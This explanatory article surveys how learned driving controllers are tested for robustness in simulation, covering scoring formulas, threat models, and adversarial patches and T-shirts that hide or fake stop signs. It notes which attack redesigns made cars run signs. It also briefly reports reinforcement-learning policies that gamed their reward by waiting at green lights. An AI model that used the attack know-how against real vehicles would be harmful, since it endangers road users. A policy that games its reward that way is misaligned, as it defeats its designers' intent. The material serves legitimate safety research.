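# Testing the robustness of learned driving controllers in simulation: which attacks and scenarios give meaningful results

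## What is tested when a learned driving controller is tested for robustness?

A learned driving controller is software made up of trained neural networks, which produce a car's planned path or its steering and speed commands, and the fixed rules around those networks. In a robustness test, engineers disturb the controller and measure how well it still drives. They may blur its camera images, place an attacker's pattern on the road, or put a reckless driver in the next lane.

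Much of this work takes place in simulators. *CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the most widely used open-source driving simulator, cites the cost of running even one robotic car and situations too dangerous to stage, such as a child running into the road. A road trial would also need to cover hundreds of millions of kilometres to show with statistical confidence that a system's fatality rate is comparable to that of human drivers, according to *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026).

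The score from a simulated test depends on the controller, the disturbance, the surrounding traffic, the simulator and the scoring formula, and any of them can cause a good or poor score. To judge a result, a reader therefore first needs to know which components connect the sensors to the wheels and exactly what the test measures.

### From sensors to steering

The CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition for driving software, allows a car up to eight cameras, two lidars (laser scanners that measure distance) and four radars, along with satellite positioning, a motion sensor and a speedometer. The car also receives a route: a list of points, sometimes hundreds of metres apart, each with a command such as "turn left". Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *AD²*, write the whole controller as one function,

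$$y_t = A(x_t),$$

where $x_t$ holds all the sensor readings at time $t$ and $y_t$ holds the steering, throttle and brake values.

$A$ usually has several stages. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2025) reviews the open-source entries to the Leaderboard from 2019 to 2023. In early entries, the network often computed steering and throttle directly from camera images. In later ones, it more often predicts waypoints, a short list of positions that the car should reach over the next moments, whose spacing also sets the speed. A PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller then turns the waypoints into commands, making corrections based on the present error, the accumulated error and how fast the error is changing.

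Fixed rules can intervene after that. In two of the entries, NEAT and TCP, if the waypoints point too far away from the next GPS target on the route, the software drops the network's direction and steers towards the target. The evaluation harness (the software around the controller that supplies routes, converts outputs to commands and computes scores) can have the same effect. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) found this for the default settings of Bench2Drive, a popular CARLA benchmark. Because a serious error in the network may never affect how the car drives, and some of the good driving in a test may come from a rule, a claim that the car is robust is different from a claim that the model is.

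Controllers also differ in how much of the chain from sensor data to driving commands a single network covers. In the modular system that Dosovitskiy and colleagues tested in the CARLA paper, one network labelled each pixel as road, lane marking, moving object and so on. A hand-written state machine with five states, including "left turn" and "hazard stop", then chose the waypoints, and a PID controller followed them. When such a car hits a pedestrian, an engineer can check whether the network labelled the pedestrian correctly. This check is harder with an end-to-end model, in which one trained network maps sensor data to a planned path or commands. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained their end-to-end model by imitation, on about 14 hours of recorded human driving.

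Some planners skip perception. PlanT 2.0, which Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) built for CARLA, receives the true positions of vehicles, pedestrians and obstacles from the simulator. Researchers can move an obstacle by changing a few numbers instead of redrawing a camera image, which allows exact experiments that are hard to run on an end-to-end model. When Gerstenecker and colleagues shifted the obstacle in a roadworks scene into the opposite lane, the planner still swerved as if its own lane were blocked. When they left the warning sign in place and removed the cones behind it, the planner did not react to the obstacle. It had apparently learned a fixed response to cones that depended little on where the obstruction was. However, because the planner receives perfect information about its surroundings, testing it cannot show the effects of perception problems such as rain on a lens.

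Reinforcement learning is a way of training, and it can go with any of these inputs. The network drives in the simulator, collects a reward and adjusts itself to collect more. The policy that Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, trained receives an error-free top-down map of its surroundings and outputs the car's action directly. Its reward at each time step is

$$r_t = RC_t \cdot \prod p_t - T,$$

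where $RC_t$ is the share of the route completed in that step, the factors $p_t$ shrink the reward for lesser faults such as speeding, and $T$ is a final deduction for a collision or a red-light violation. Either of those also ends the episode. The choice of reward shapes the behaviour that a later test will find. With an older and more elaborate reward, which paid the car for standing correctly at red lights, Jaeger and colleagues saw policies that waited at green lights for the next red.

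A network trained by imitation learns from situations that a competent driver got into, so it has little practice at recovering from its own mistakes. A test can expose this weakness only if it lets mistakes accumulate.

### Open loop and closed loop

An open-loop test runs the controller on recorded data, so the controller's output does not affect what it receives next. The tester compares each planned path with the one the human driver took, for instance by measuring the average distance between them. In a closed-loop test, the controller's actions move the vehicle, which changes the controller's next inputs.

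If a disturbance shifts every planned path ten centimetres to the left, an open-loop test records a ten-centimetre error in each frame, which looks harmless. In closed loop, the car is soon ten centimetres off centre, and its next images come from that new position. It may then steer back or drift further until its images resemble nothing in its training data, and the open-loop error is the same in both cases.

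Simulators close the loop to different degrees:

- CARLA simulates artificial towns with weather, traffic, pedestrians and vehicle physics, and it produces fresh sensor readings from wherever the car happens to be.
- nuPlan simulates how road users move in real traffic scenes, drawn from 1,282 hours of driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore.
- MetaDrive offers a graphical simulation of recorded scenes, those of nuPlan among them.

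In nuPlan, the planner proposes a path, a tracking algorithm follows it, and a simple vehicle model computes where the car ends up. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) describes two settings for the other traffic. Non-reactive vehicles repeat their recorded movements whatever the tested car does. Reactive vehicles follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that adjusts their speed to the traffic ahead. Pedestrians and cyclists repeat their recorded movements in both settings.

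These differences limit which disturbances a simulator can test. *NuPlan* (2021), the first description of the nuPlan benchmark, rules out generating new camera views for a car that leaves its recorded path. A planner that works from object positions can still run there in closed loop. But testing how a camera-based controller behaves after fog has pushed it off course requires a simulator such as CARLA, which can generate images from the car's new position.

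### Average, worst case and real exposure

A controller's robustness, as a measurable property, is its performance over a stated set of disturbances. The set has to be stated because a controller can be robust to fog and still fail in glare. Even with the set fixed, a tester might report at least three different quantities.

Let $D$ be the set of disturbances and $F(d)$ the share of trips that end in failure under disturbance $d$. Let $q(d)$ be the share of disturbed trips on real roads in which $d$ is the disturbance. Then

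$$\text{average} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d\in D} F(d)$$

$$\text{worst case} = \max_{d\in D} F(d)$$

$$\text{failure probability under real exposure} = \sum_{d\in D} q(d)\,F(d)$$

The average gives every disturbance in the set equal weight, the worst case depends on only one disturbance, and the exposure figure weights each disturbance by how often drivers meet it. An invented example with two controllers shows how much the three figures can differ.

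| Failures per 1,000 trips | Share of disturbed trips | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light rain | 97% | 4 | 2 |
| Low sun | 2% | 10 | 100 |
| Dirty lens | 1% | 160 | 120 |
| **Average over the set** | | **58** | 74 |
| **Worst case over the set** | | 160 | **120** |
| **Under real exposure** | | 5.7 | **5.1** |

Controller A does better on the average, and B does better on the worst case and the exposure figure. In a city where low sun accounts for 4% of disturbed trips and light rain for 95%, the same controllers would have the same averages and worst cases, but their exposure figures would be 5.8 for A and 7.1 for B. A would be the safer car there, even though B is safer in the first city.

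Most robustness benchmarks can compute only the first two quantities, because they lack $q$. The average also depends on how the designer divides up the conditions. If the designer splits "dirty lens" into mud, dust and insects, with the same failure rates for each, dirty-lens conditions make up three fifths of the set instead of one third, and B overtakes A on the average too (92 against 99). The reported worst case is only the worst that the testers found, and a worse one may exist.

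### Driving score and success rate

So far "failure" has stood for any bad outcome. In CARLA experiments the usual measure is the driving score (DS), which multiplies the share of the route completed by penalties for infractions. Under version 2.0 of the competition rules, set out in the CARLA Leaderboard's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, the score for one route is

$$DS = R \cdot \prod_j p_j^{\,n_j},$$

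where $R$ is the percentage of the route completed, $n_j$ is the number of infractions of type $j$ and $p_j$ is the coefficient for that type. Take a car that completes 80% of its route, hits one vehicle and runs one red light. The coefficients are 0.60 and 0.70, so the score is $80 \times 0.60 \times 0.70 = 33.6$.

Version 2.1, which took effect in March 2025, has a different formula and different coefficients. According to the CARLA Leaderboard's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, the score is now

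$$DS = \frac{R}{1 + \sum_j c_j n_j}.$$

The same drive earns $80 / (1 + 0.70 + 0.40) \approx 38.1$.

| Infraction | Version 2.0 (multiplier; lower is harsher) | Version 2.1 (added to the divisor; higher is harsher) |
|---|---|---|
| Collision with a pedestrian | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Collision with a vehicle | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Collision with a fixed object | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 | 0.40 |
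| Running a stop sign | 0.80 | 0.25 |

The organisers changed the formula because competitors had discovered that stopping early could raise their score. Under the old rules, a car that runs one red light in every fifth of its route scores $60 \times 0.7^3 = 20.6$ if it stops after three fifths, but only $100 \times 0.7^5 = 16.8$ if it finishes. Under the new rules, it scores 27.3 if it stops there and 33.3 if it finishes. The CARLA Leaderboard advises against comparing scores across the two versions. Research papers still use the older product form, so a driving score means little unless the reader knows which rules produced it.

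Success rate (SR) is a simpler measure, the share of test routes that the car finishes without a disqualifying infraction. *Bench2Drive* (Jia, Yang et al., 2024) counts a route as a success only if the car arrives within the allotted time and breaks no traffic rule. The car in the worked example fails, and it would also have failed if its only infraction had been running one red light.

Driving score and success rate can rank controllers differently. On Bench2Drive, Gerstenecker and colleagues report that PlanT 2.0 has a higher driving score than an earlier planner, Think2Drive (92.4 against 91.9), but a lower success rate (83.8% against 85.4%). Both gaps are smaller than the variation between training runs of PlanT 2.0, so neither planner has a clear lead.

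A more serious problem for robustness work is that an attack that freezes a car can lower the driving score as much as one that causes a crash. A car that drives faultlessly for 33.6% of its route and then stops for good scores 33.6, the same as the car that hit another vehicle and ran a red light. Only the separate counts of collisions, violations and blocked vehicles distinguish the two cases.

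### What a threat model states

Exposure weights suit disturbances that arise without intent. Researchers use the term "corruption" for a change to sensor data that imitates weather, wear or a fault and that nobody has optimised against the controller. An attacker can choose the junction, the hour and the pattern, so past frequencies are a poor guide to the conditions of an attack. The tester then needs a threat model instead of $q$, describing what the attacker wants, knows and can change.

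In Wong and colleagues' threat model, the attacker wants the car to stop or leave its lane. The attacker knows the internal parameters of the network that processes camera images, which makes this a white-box attack, but has no access to the PID controller or the fixed rules. The attacker can place one printed patch on a surface such as a road or a sign, but cannot alter it afterwards or change the lidar or GPS readings. The patch may be conspicuous, because Wong and colleagues assume that no human is supervising the car.

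Sahu and colleagues assume a quite different attacker, who wants only to disrupt the driving in any way possible. This attacker has no access to the network's parameters (a black-box attack) and, in their strict version, cannot even submit trial inputs to the controller and observe the response. But the attacker can interfere with all the camera images while the car is moving.

The last part of a threat model is the perturbation budget, the limit on how much, how often and for how long a test may change the inputs. In one attack, which adds ghost objects to the image, Sahu and colleagues cap the change to any pixel value at 4 or 8 units. In another, they blur the image at intervals ranging from every time step to every eleventh. At twenty steps a second, the longest interval gives one blurred frame roughly every half second.

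Wong's attacker knows far more than Sahu's but can alter far less of the input, so neither is simply stronger. A ranking of controllers under one threat model may not hold under the other, and saying only that a controller "withstood adversarial attacks" leaves out most of what a reader needs to know.

### False confidence and false alarm

A simulation test can miss a real failure or report one that would not occur in reality. Lambertenghi and colleagues use the term "false confidence" for the first error when it arises because the simulator is less demanding than reality. The second is a false alarm, which leads engineers to look for a defect in the controller when the defect is in the simulator. A weak attack can also produce false confidence, as can a formula that gives credit for standing still.

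Replayed traffic is a known source of false alarms. *NuPlan* cites earlier work in which the vast majority of interventions in closed-loop simulation arose because the other vehicles could not react. If the tested car brakes a little earlier than the human driver did in the recording, the replayed car behind drives into it, causing a collision that an ordinary driver would have prevented.

An experiment by Wong and colleagues shows how a test can either understate or overstate the danger of an attack. Their first patch against the TCP agent did not account for how CARLA's lighting alters colours, and it had no effect. A tester who stopped there would have reported that the car was robust. A second patch, which accounted for lighting and colour, stopped the car in all three trials. But the team had also switched off the simulator's lighting effects on the patch, which made the attack easier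 to optimise and made the patch look less realistic. Simulation alone cannot show whether a printed patch would be less effective in real sunlight. If it would, the second result overstates the danger.

False confidence is also harder to discover than a false alarm. Engineers can try to reproduce a simulated crash on a test track, and if it does not recur, they have found a false alarm. False confidence gives them no crash to reproduce, so they may discover it only when a stronger attack, a different simulator or a real road produces the failure that the first test missed.

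## Does fooling a neural network make the car drive dangerously?

An attack succeeds at the component level when it causes an error in one network, such as an object detector missing a stop sign in one camera image. It succeeds at the system level only if the vehicle itself crosses the stop line, leaves its lane or hits something. For *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues (2024) searched for research on system-level attacks and narrowed 9,748 results to 21 papers.

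Most published attacks have been tested only at the component level. *SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) surveyed attacks on driving networks and defences against them, and found system-level tests in 25.4% of the work. For camera-based object detection, the most popular target, the share was 7.4%. A published success rate of 90% therefore usually means that a detector failed on 90% of some set of images, and that nobody tested how a car would have responded.

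### Stop signs that the detector missed

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, checked this for stop signs. They used three published attacks, each of which adds a printed pattern to the sign so that a detector will miss it. They tested the attacks on three versions of YOLO, a family of fast detectors, and on the slower Faster R-CNN.

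The team printed full-size signs, stood them beside a real road and filmed them along the path a car would take, from 45 metres away to 4. They divided this approach into nine distance bands and measured how often each detector found the sign in each band. In a simulator, a vehicle then drove towards a stop sign while software randomly deleted the sign from the detector's output to match the measured rates. If an attack hid the sign in 60% of the frames in a band, the software dropped 60% of the detections there. The rest of the car worked normally, with an object tracker, a planner from Baidu's Apollo driving software and a PID controller for speed.

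At the component level, the five pairings of attack and detector had success rates from 5.2% to 71.2%. In the simulator, the team ran each pairing 10 times at each of three speeds (25, 30 and 35 mph), and the car never crossed the stop line.

### Why the car still stopped

A car travelling at speed $v$ that brakes with deceleration $a$ needs a distance of

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

to stop. At 30 mph (13.4 metres per second), braking hard at 6 m/s² takes $13.4^2/12 \approx 15$ metres, which is also the figure that Wang and colleagues give. To make the car run the sign, an attack has to keep the sign from the planner until the car is about 15 metres away.

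One of the attacks on YOLO v3 worked well at long range but failed between 15 and 20 metres, where the car had to decide what to do. It hid the sign completely beyond 25 metres, but the detector found the sign in 38.2% of frames between 20 and 25 metres and in 90.4% between 15 and 20 metres, compared with 100% for an unaltered sign. At 30 mph, the car crosses the 15 to 20 metre range in 0.37 seconds, during which a camera running at 20 frames per second takes about seven images. If detection in each image is independent, the probability that the detector misses the sign in all seven is $0.096^7$, or less than one in ten million.

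The tracker gives the car further protection because it links detections across frames and keeps an object on record when the detector briefly loses it. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes recommended settings for a camera at 30 frames per second. The tracker adds an object after 6 frames of detection and deletes it only after 60 frames without one. An attacker who only hides the sign must therefore fool the detector in 60 consecutive frames, during which a car at 30 mph travels 27 metres. Even if the attack works in 98% of frames, the chance of 60 successes in a row is only $0.98^{60} \approx 30\%$.

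In an earlier case study, Shen and colleagues simulated three stop-sign attacks at five speeds from 10 to 30 mph, in varied light and weather. All three were highly effective against the detector at close range, but two never caused a violation. The tracker had recorded the sign before the detector stopped reporting it, so the car kept braking. The third attack succeeded only at 10 mph, when the car was moving slowly enough for the tracker to delete the sign before the car reached the line.

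The highest component-level figure for the original attacks, 71.2%, is also weaker than it looks. It belongs to an attack on YOLO v2, and the detection rates behind it are these:

| Distance to the sign | Unaltered sign detected | Attacked sign detected |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 100% | 58.2% |
| 5–10 m | 100% | 90.0% |
| 10–15 m | 71.3% | 76.2% |
| 15–20 m | 31.3% | 34.6% |
| 20–45 m (five bands) | 0% | 0–0.1% |

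The 71.2% is the plain average of the miss rates in the nine bands. In five of those bands, YOLO v2 could not find any stop sign, attacked or not, and each counts as a complete or almost complete success for the attack. By the same calculation, the detector misses an ordinary stop sign 66.4% of the time, so a component-level success rate means little without the rate for an unaltered object. The attack lowered the detection rate only within 10 metres of the sign, and a car travelling at 25 mph needs about 10 metres to stop.

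The finding of no violations is also open to doubt, because the simulator dropped each detection independently. Real misses probably come in runs, since consecutive images share the same light and nearly the same viewing angle. A tracker deletes an object after a long run of misses, so the simulation may have understated the attacks' effect.

The finding also depends on how the car brakes and how its tracker works. Wang and colleagues repeated the 35 mph test for one attack on YOLO v5 under six combinations of settings, and the car ran the sign in 18% of runs on average. With the tracker settings of Autoware, an open-source driving system, the car ran the sign in 50% of runs under gentle braking (3.4 m/s²) and in none under hard braking. Gentle braking from 35 mph takes 36 metres instead of 20, and at that distance the attack hid the sign almost completely. Older attacks worked without special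 settings when the target was a pedestrian instead of a sign. A printed T-shirt designed to hide its wearer from a detector led to collisions in 47% of runs.

Wang and colleagues conclude that earlier attacks cannot achieve any system-level effects. Their results support this only for stop signs, and only under the settings of their main experiment.

### An attack designed around the whole car

An attacker can take into account the tracker and the braking distance, either of which can make an attack fail. Jia and colleagues designed an attack that accounts for the tracker. It erased an object from the detector's output and added a false detection slightly to one side, which the tracker registered as movement. After three attacked frames, the tracker was following the wrong path in nearly 100% of cases. Attacks that only erased the object succeeded in at most 25%. The test used 20 recorded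 video clips and no car drove on the tracker's output, so it shows only that the attack can corrupt that output.

Wang and colleagues redesigned two of the stop-sign attacks to account for the car's motion. They focused on distances between where the detector can first find the sign and where the car can no longer stop in time. They also changed the mix of sign sizes used to create the pattern. A sign's size in the image is inversely proportional to its distance, so an approaching camera records many frames of a small sign and few of a large one. Earlier attacks had treated all sizes as equally common.

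| Original → redesigned attack | YOLO v2 | YOLO v3 | YOLO v5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component-level success, all distances | 71.2% → 87.8% | 53.3% → 70.4% | 41.0% → 62.3% |
| Component-level success, critical distances | 33.1% → 84.6% | 33.8% → 65.6% | 26.6% → 57.4% |
| Violations at 25 mph | 0% → 100% | 0% → 40% | 0% → 10% |
| Violations at 30 mph | left out | 0% → 100% | 0% → 80% |
| Violations at 35 mph | left out | left out | 0% → 100% |

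Across the six combinations in the table, the average violation rate rose from zero to about 70%. Component-level success over all distances rose by only 17 to 21 percentage points, because most of the improvement was in the few distance bands where it could change the car's behaviour. Ranked by overall component-level success, the original attack on YOLO v2 (71.2%) is still ahead of the redesigned attack on YOLO v5 (62.3%). But the redesigned attack made the car run the sign in most runs at 30 and 35 mph, while the original never did so at any speed.

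The attack was least effective at 25 mph. A slower car needs less distance to stop, so the attack has to keep working at close range, where the sign fills more of the image and is harder to hide. The 10% figure for YOLO v5 at that speed required an extra adjustment to the pattern.

The 70% calls for some caution because each cell is based on 10 runs and the attackers had full access to each detector's parameters. The team also excluded the speeds at which the car sometimes ran an unaltered sign. That rule is sensible but hard to reconcile with their first experiment, which lists no violations for unaltered signs at any of the three speeds.

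### Signs that a commercial car keeps in memory

Most attackers cannot inspect a commercial car's neural network, so they have to create a pattern using a public detector and hope that it also works on the car. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested this approach on four recent car models from leading brands in the United States. The team reproduced three published attacks, created each pattern with two different public detectors, and put the resulting signs on the roof of a parking structure. Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise 25 mph speed-limit signs, which gave 30 combinations of attack, detector, car and sign. The team tested each combination in three drives and counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign on its dashboard when it should have.

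In 28 of the 30 combinations, the attack never worked. The other two worked in all three runs, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The papers that introduced the attacks had reported an average success rate of 51.6% when they transferred a pattern from one detector to another. Those earlier figures also predicted poorly which attack would succeed. The attack with the best reported transfer rate (89.8%) did not fool any of the cars, while the one with the worst (18.9%) reliably hid a stop sign from one of them.

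The gap between 6.67% and 51.6% is partly because the lower figure is based on complete drives past a sign and the higher one on detector errors. Three runs per combination is also very few, because an attack that works 60% of the time has a 6% chance of failing all three. The overall pattern is more reliable than the result for any single combination, since none of the 84 runs across 28 combinations succeeded.

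Wang and colleagues suspected that the cars were storing signs. To test this, they showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, removed it, waited for up to a minute and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars behaved as if the sign were still there. An ordinary tracker typically deletes a lost object within about three seconds, but these cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed its position. The team calls this design spatial memorization.

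Spatial memorization affects two types of attack in opposite ways. A hiding attack makes the car miss a real sign, and an appearing attack makes it report a sign that does not exist. Suppose that the car has $n$ moments during its approach at which a detection would enter its memory, and that the attack succeeds at each moment with probability $p$, independently of the others. A hiding attack must succeed every time, because a single detection puts the sign in memory. An appearing attack has to succeed only once, so it fails only if it fails at every moment:

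$$P_{\text{hiding}} = p^n, \qquad P_{\text{appearing}} = 1-(1-p)^n.$$

With $p = 0.9$ and $n = 10$, the hiding attack succeeds with probability $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$. The appearing attack fails only with probability $0.1^{10}$, or one in ten billion. Other values of $p$ give the following results for ten moments:

| Success at each moment | Hiding attack on the whole approach | Appearing attack on the whole approach |
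|---|---|---|
| 10% | almost 0% | 65% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 35% | almost 100% |
| 99% | 90% | almost 100% |

For a car with this memory, an appearing attack that looks weak in a component-level test can therefore be a serious threat, while a hiding attack that looks strong can be nearly useless.

The assumption of independence is probably wrong, because glare that defeats the pattern at one moment will probably defeat it at the next. At the extreme, if all ten moments have the same outcome, both types of attack succeed with probability 0.9. A hiding attack's true chance of success is therefore probably somewhere between 35% and 90%, and the formula probably understates it by giving the lowest figure in that range.

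Speed also matters, because it changes $n$. Wang and colleagues drove at 5 mph for safety, so a car took about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres. At 30 mph it would take less than 4. If the car had one chance per second to store the sign, and $p$ were 0.9, a hiding attack would succeed in about 10% of approaches at 5 mph and 66% at 30 mph. The rooftop test may therefore make the cars look more robust than they would be on an ordinary street. In Shen and colleagues' simulation, low speed helped the attacker, because the tracker deleted the sign after a fixed time. A slow test can therefore understate or overstate a car's robustness, depending on the kind of memory the car has.

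Wang and colleagues also applied their own version of these formulas to detection rates measured outdoors with printed stop signs. One hiding attack had an average success rate of 56.8% per frame but only 6.6% for the whole approach, and a second had 87.1% per frame and 45.1% for the whole approach. An appearing attack from the same paper as the second hiding attack reached 87.6% for the whole approach, although its per-frame success rate was only about a third of that hiding attack's. The whole-approach rates are calculated, not measured on the road, and the team tested only hiding attacks on the commercial cars.

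Spatial memorization cannot be the whole reason the attacks failed, because the one car without it resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign recognition, and both successful attacks were against a car that has it. The manufacturers may use detectors that differ greatly from the public ones. The team judged success by the dashboard display, so the experiment does not show how any of the cars would have driven.

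### Errors that do not reach the steering wheel

In CARLA Leaderboard agents, fixed rules and low-level control can also keep a network's error from affecting how the car drives. Wong and colleagues, whose patch stopped the TCP agent, attacked two more agents that rely on cameras, NEAT and Rails. They tried to make the agents stop on a straight road, and to make TCP and NEAT steer the wrong way.

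The stopping attack worked on all three agents. With TCP, the car drove normally over both a patch of random noise and the patch made without the lighting correction, so an unfamiliar square on the road was not enough to stop it.

The steering attacks fooled the networks, but the cars stayed in their lanes. On the straight road, the patch made TCP's network aim left, towards the opposing lane, but the agent did not steer left. Both agents have a GPS rule that can overrule the network. To test this protection, Wong and colleagues bypassed the networks and set the predicted direction to a constant left turn. The cars still stayed in their lanes, so even a patch with complete control over the predicted direction would have failed there. For TCP, the team calculates that the GPS rules alone make steering attacks impossible in at least 30% of locations in the simulated town.

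The team then switched the rules off. TCP left its lane, which confirms that the rule had been keeping it in the lane. NEAT still followed its right turn, and Wong and colleagues think its PID controller was the likely reason. But when they fed NEAT a constant wrong direction with the rules off, the PID controller passed the command on and the car left its lane. The controller had apparently smoothed out a weak error from the patch and would not have stopped a strong one.

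The rules probably failed to prevent the stopping attacks because they check only direction. A false left turn conflicts with the GPS route, but a car stopped in its lane is still pointing the right way. The rules therefore protect against only one kind of error, and a test that tried only steering attacks would have made these agents look more robust than they are.

These results come from two locations in one simulated town, and none of the three agents combines camera images with lidar. Switching off the lighting effects on the patches also favoured the attacker, but the attacker knew nothing about the rules or the PID controller. An attacker who did could design the attack to get around them, much as the stop-sign attack was redesigned to account for braking distance.

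The stopping attack kept the car from finishing its route, which is a system-level failure under the Leaderboard's rules. An unnecessary stop may be harmless on an empty street but may cause a rear-end collision on a busy one.

### How long an error has to last

If the car doesn't remember signs, it also has to keep detecting a false stop sign for the attack to work. In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) tested an appearing attack on SimLingo, a CARLA agent that uses a language model to interpret camera images. They removed the stop sign from a simulated intersection and added pedestrians wearing T-shirts with a picture of a red flower. The picture contained a pattern designed to make a detector report a stop sign.

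When one pedestrian wearing the picture walked beside the car, SimLingo reported a stop sign an average of 11.4 times per run, compared with 7.0 times for a pedestrian in plain clothing. The car never came to a full stop for a false sign in 10 runs, though one such report could have been enough to stop a car with spatial memorization. The team then made the picture larger by splitting it between two pedestrians. The car never stopped when they stood still, but it stopped in 5 of 10 runs when they walked alongside it and stayed in view.

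The controls weaken the claim that the hidden pattern made the car stop. The car stopped in 5 of 10 runs with the pattern, 3 of 10 with the same flower but no pattern, and 1 of 10 with plain clothing. With so few runs, chance could easily explain the difference between 5 and 3, and could plausibly explain the difference between 5 and 1 (Fisher's exact test gives p-values of 0.65 and 0.14). Movement had a much clearer effect. Over all seven combinations of clothing for two pedestrians, the car stopped in 19 of 70 runs when they walked and in none of 70 when they stood still.

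The choice of agent mattered as much as the attack. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues needed an agent that stops at a stop sign and drives on when there is none, and only SimLingo did so among the 27 agents available in their software. They suggest the others may have learned to ignore stop signs because the Leaderboard's penalty for running one is mild. An agent that ignores stop signs would have driven past the pedestrians in every run, so it would have counted as perfectly robust.

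## Can recorded driving data replace a closed-loop test?

Closed-loop tests are slow and noisy. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a CARLA benchmark takes hours for each model, and that the same model's driving score can vary by about 5 points from run to run. An open-loop test on recorded data is fast, gives the same result every time and uses real camera images. It could replace the closed-loop test if its scores predicted how the controller drives in closed loop.

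### How small errors compound

Suppose that a controller makes an error with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step while it is in a familiar situation. An error takes it into an unfamiliar one, where in the worst case it makes an error at every remaining step. Over $T$ steps, the expected number of errors is

$$\text{open loop: } \varepsilon T, \qquad \text{closed loop: about } \tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon T^2 \text{ (for small } \varepsilon T\text{)}.$$

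The open-loop figure is lower because an error never affects the next recorded frame. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and a 20-second drive at ten steps per second, the expected number of errors is 0.2 in the open-loop test and about 19 in the closed-loop test. A second controller with the same $\varepsilon$ that gets back to its lane within five steps would make only about one error in closed loop. Both controllers have the same expected open-loop result, because that test never puts either of them in a situation it has to recover from.

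Timing errors can compound too. Wang and colleagues describe a planner that drives slightly too slowly and loses about 2% of one subscore over four seconds. On a full route, the same slowness may make the car miss a green light, wait through the red and eventually run out of time.

### Why distance to the human path is a poor measure

The traditional open-loop measure is path error, the average distance between the controller's path and the human driver's. It penalizes any choice that differs from the human's, even a correct one. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) point out in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* that merging left and merging right can have the same path error even if one of the lanes is occupied.

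Most recorded driving is also easy. About 75% of the scenes in nuScenes, a popular dataset of recorded drives, involve simple straight driving, according to *NAVSIM* (2024). AD-MLP, a small network that ignores the cameras and extrapolates from the car's own motion, achieved state-of-the-art path errors on nuScenes. In *Bridging Past and Future*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2025) fed blank images to their model, BridgeAD. Its path error rose from 0.59 to 2.76 metres, but only 1.83% of its planned paths led to a collision.

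Zhang and colleagues also report how often three older models collided in staged emergencies in a closed-loop simulator. The order is the exact reverse of the open-loop one:

| Model | Collision rate, open loop | Collision rate, staged closed loop |
|---|---|---|
| SparseDrive | 0.10% | 93.9% |
| VAD | 0.21% | 92.5% |
| UniAD | 0.61% | 88.6% |

The staged scenarios were much more dangerous than the recorded ones, so only the controllers' rankings can be compared between the two. The closed-loop differences between controllers are also small. When the testers added a step that adjusts each planned path before the car follows it, VAD did better than UniAD (50.7% against 68.7%; lower is better).

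On Bench2Drive, UniAD has less than half the path error of TCP-traj, a version of the TCP agent that follows predicted waypoints, but a much lower driving score. This is the best-known mismatch between the two measures on that benchmark.

| Model | Path error | Driving score | Learned from an expert's internal features |
|---|---|---|---|
| BridgeAD | 0.71 m | 50.1 | no |
| UniAD | 0.73 m | 45.8 | no |
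| VAD | 0.91 m | 42.4 | no |
| AD-MLP | 3.64 m | 18.1 | no |
| ThinkTwice | 0.95 m | 62.4 | yes |
| DriveAdapter | 1.01 m | 64.2 | yes |
| TCP-traj | 1.70 m | 59.9 | yes |
| TCP | 1.70 m | 40.7 | yes |

The comparison between TCP-traj and UniAD is weaker evidence against path error than it first appears, because TCP-traj was trained with help from an expert planner. It also receives target points along the route, while UniAD gets only commands such as "turn left", as Yasarla, Hegde and colleagues (2026) note in *MAPLE*. Among the four models without expert help, ranking by path error gives the same order as ranking by driving score. *DriveE2E* (2025), a benchmark with more varied scenes, likewise found that AD-MLP did worst on both kinds of test and that UniAD and VAD did well on both. But TCP and TCP-traj, which are closely related, differ by 19 points in driving score despite having the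 same path error.

*A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) describes an older experiment that showed a similarly weak relationship. Codevilla and colleagues compared 45 models in CARLA and found a correlation of only 0.39 between squared error and closed-loop success. Three other error measures each had a correlation above 0.6.

### Scoring a plan by its consequences

*NAVSIM* replaces the distance measure with a very short simulation:

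1. The model receives real sensor data from one moment of a recorded drive, along with the car's speed, its acceleration and a command (left, straight or right).
2. It plans a path for the next 4 seconds and gets no further input.
3. Software moves a simplified car along that path in steps of a tenth of a second, on a map seen from above. The other road users repeat their recorded movements.
4. A formula scores what happened.

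The formula is

$$\text{PDMS} = NC \times DAC \times \frac{5\,EP + 5\,TTC + 2\,C}{12}.$$

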